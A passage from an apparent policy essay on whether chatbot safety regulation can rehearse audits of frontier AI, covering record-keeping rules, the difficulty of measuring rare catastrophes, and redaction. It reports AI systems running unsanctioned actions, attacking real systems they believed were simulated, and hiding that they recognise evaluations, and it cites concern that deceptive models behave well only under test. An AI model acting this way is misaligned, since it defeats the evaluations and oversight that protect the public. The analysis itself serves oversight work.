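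A useful rule would set how long companies must keep transcripts, define what counts as an incident, and require companies to report how they searched as well as what they found. It would also let an outsider choose some of the records. As far as its account shows, Anthropic had no plan to look again at the overlooked transcripts until it had to collect them for someone else.

### Where the comparison breaks down

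Harm to minors is common enough to count, as eSafety did in its survey of children, but a catastrophe caused by AI may have no precedent. Testing cannot easily make up for the missing data, because ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million would take about 30 million independent tests without a failure.

Evaluators can count warning signs. Nine unsanctioned runs out of 43 is about 21%, and with so few runs the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. But nobody knows how to convert that rate into the probability of a disaster. A regulator can also accept a slow correction when most of the harm is limited and visible. The ICO let Snap finish an adequate risk assessment long after launch, but that approach would be a poor way to handle irreversible harm.

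A chatbot may mistake an adult tester for a child, but frontier models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Suspicion can also make a model's behaviour look worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the company's staff or partners had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so it may have attacked real systems because it believed they were fake. Test results, good or bad, therefore need to come with evidence about what the model believed was happening.

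Finally, some frontier evidence is dangerous to publish. Publishing a chatbot's failure rate may embarrass its provider, but publishing how to switch off an AI company's monitoring could help someone do it. This is a good reason to let a trusted evaluator see more than the public. It is a less convincing reason to withhold commercially sensitive evidence, although Anthropic can argue that helping its competitors move faster is itself a risk. An evaluator should at least say whether each redaction was made because the evidence is dangerous or because it is commercially sensitive, and whether the missing evidence changed its conclusion.

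### A useful rehearsal or training in box-ticking?

Chatbot regulation can serve as a rehearsal for frontier AI assurance because mistakes in it have comparatively minor consequences. eSafety asked companies for an error rate without settling how to measure it, and received figures nobody could compare. It is much better to learn to define the measure first from four small companion services than from the first official audit of a model that could do lasting damage. Legislators have learned too, and a year later the Australian government asked providers, in its draft law, to state how well they expected each safeguard to work and why. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also had to gather test results and approval records for the FTC, so they should find it easier to gather them for an auditor.

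The opposing view is that companies and regulators would be practising the wrong thing. Snap satisfied the ICO with a better document, without having to show how often its chatbot gave a teenager a bad reply. Ajeya Cotra's argument about frontier models in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) supports this worry. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor who has to check something will check what is easy, such as whether a committee met, and the public may take the auditor's approval as proof of safety. Cotra would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the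 evaluators.

Cotra's argument seems right about certificates, but it is a much weaker objection to requirements that a company produce records. Anthropic's fourth incident came to light because staff had to gather transcripts for an outsider, and they could recognise it without an agreed theory of misalignment. The auditors due by 31 December could begin by asking all six companies for the same kind of records, without waiting for the January standards.
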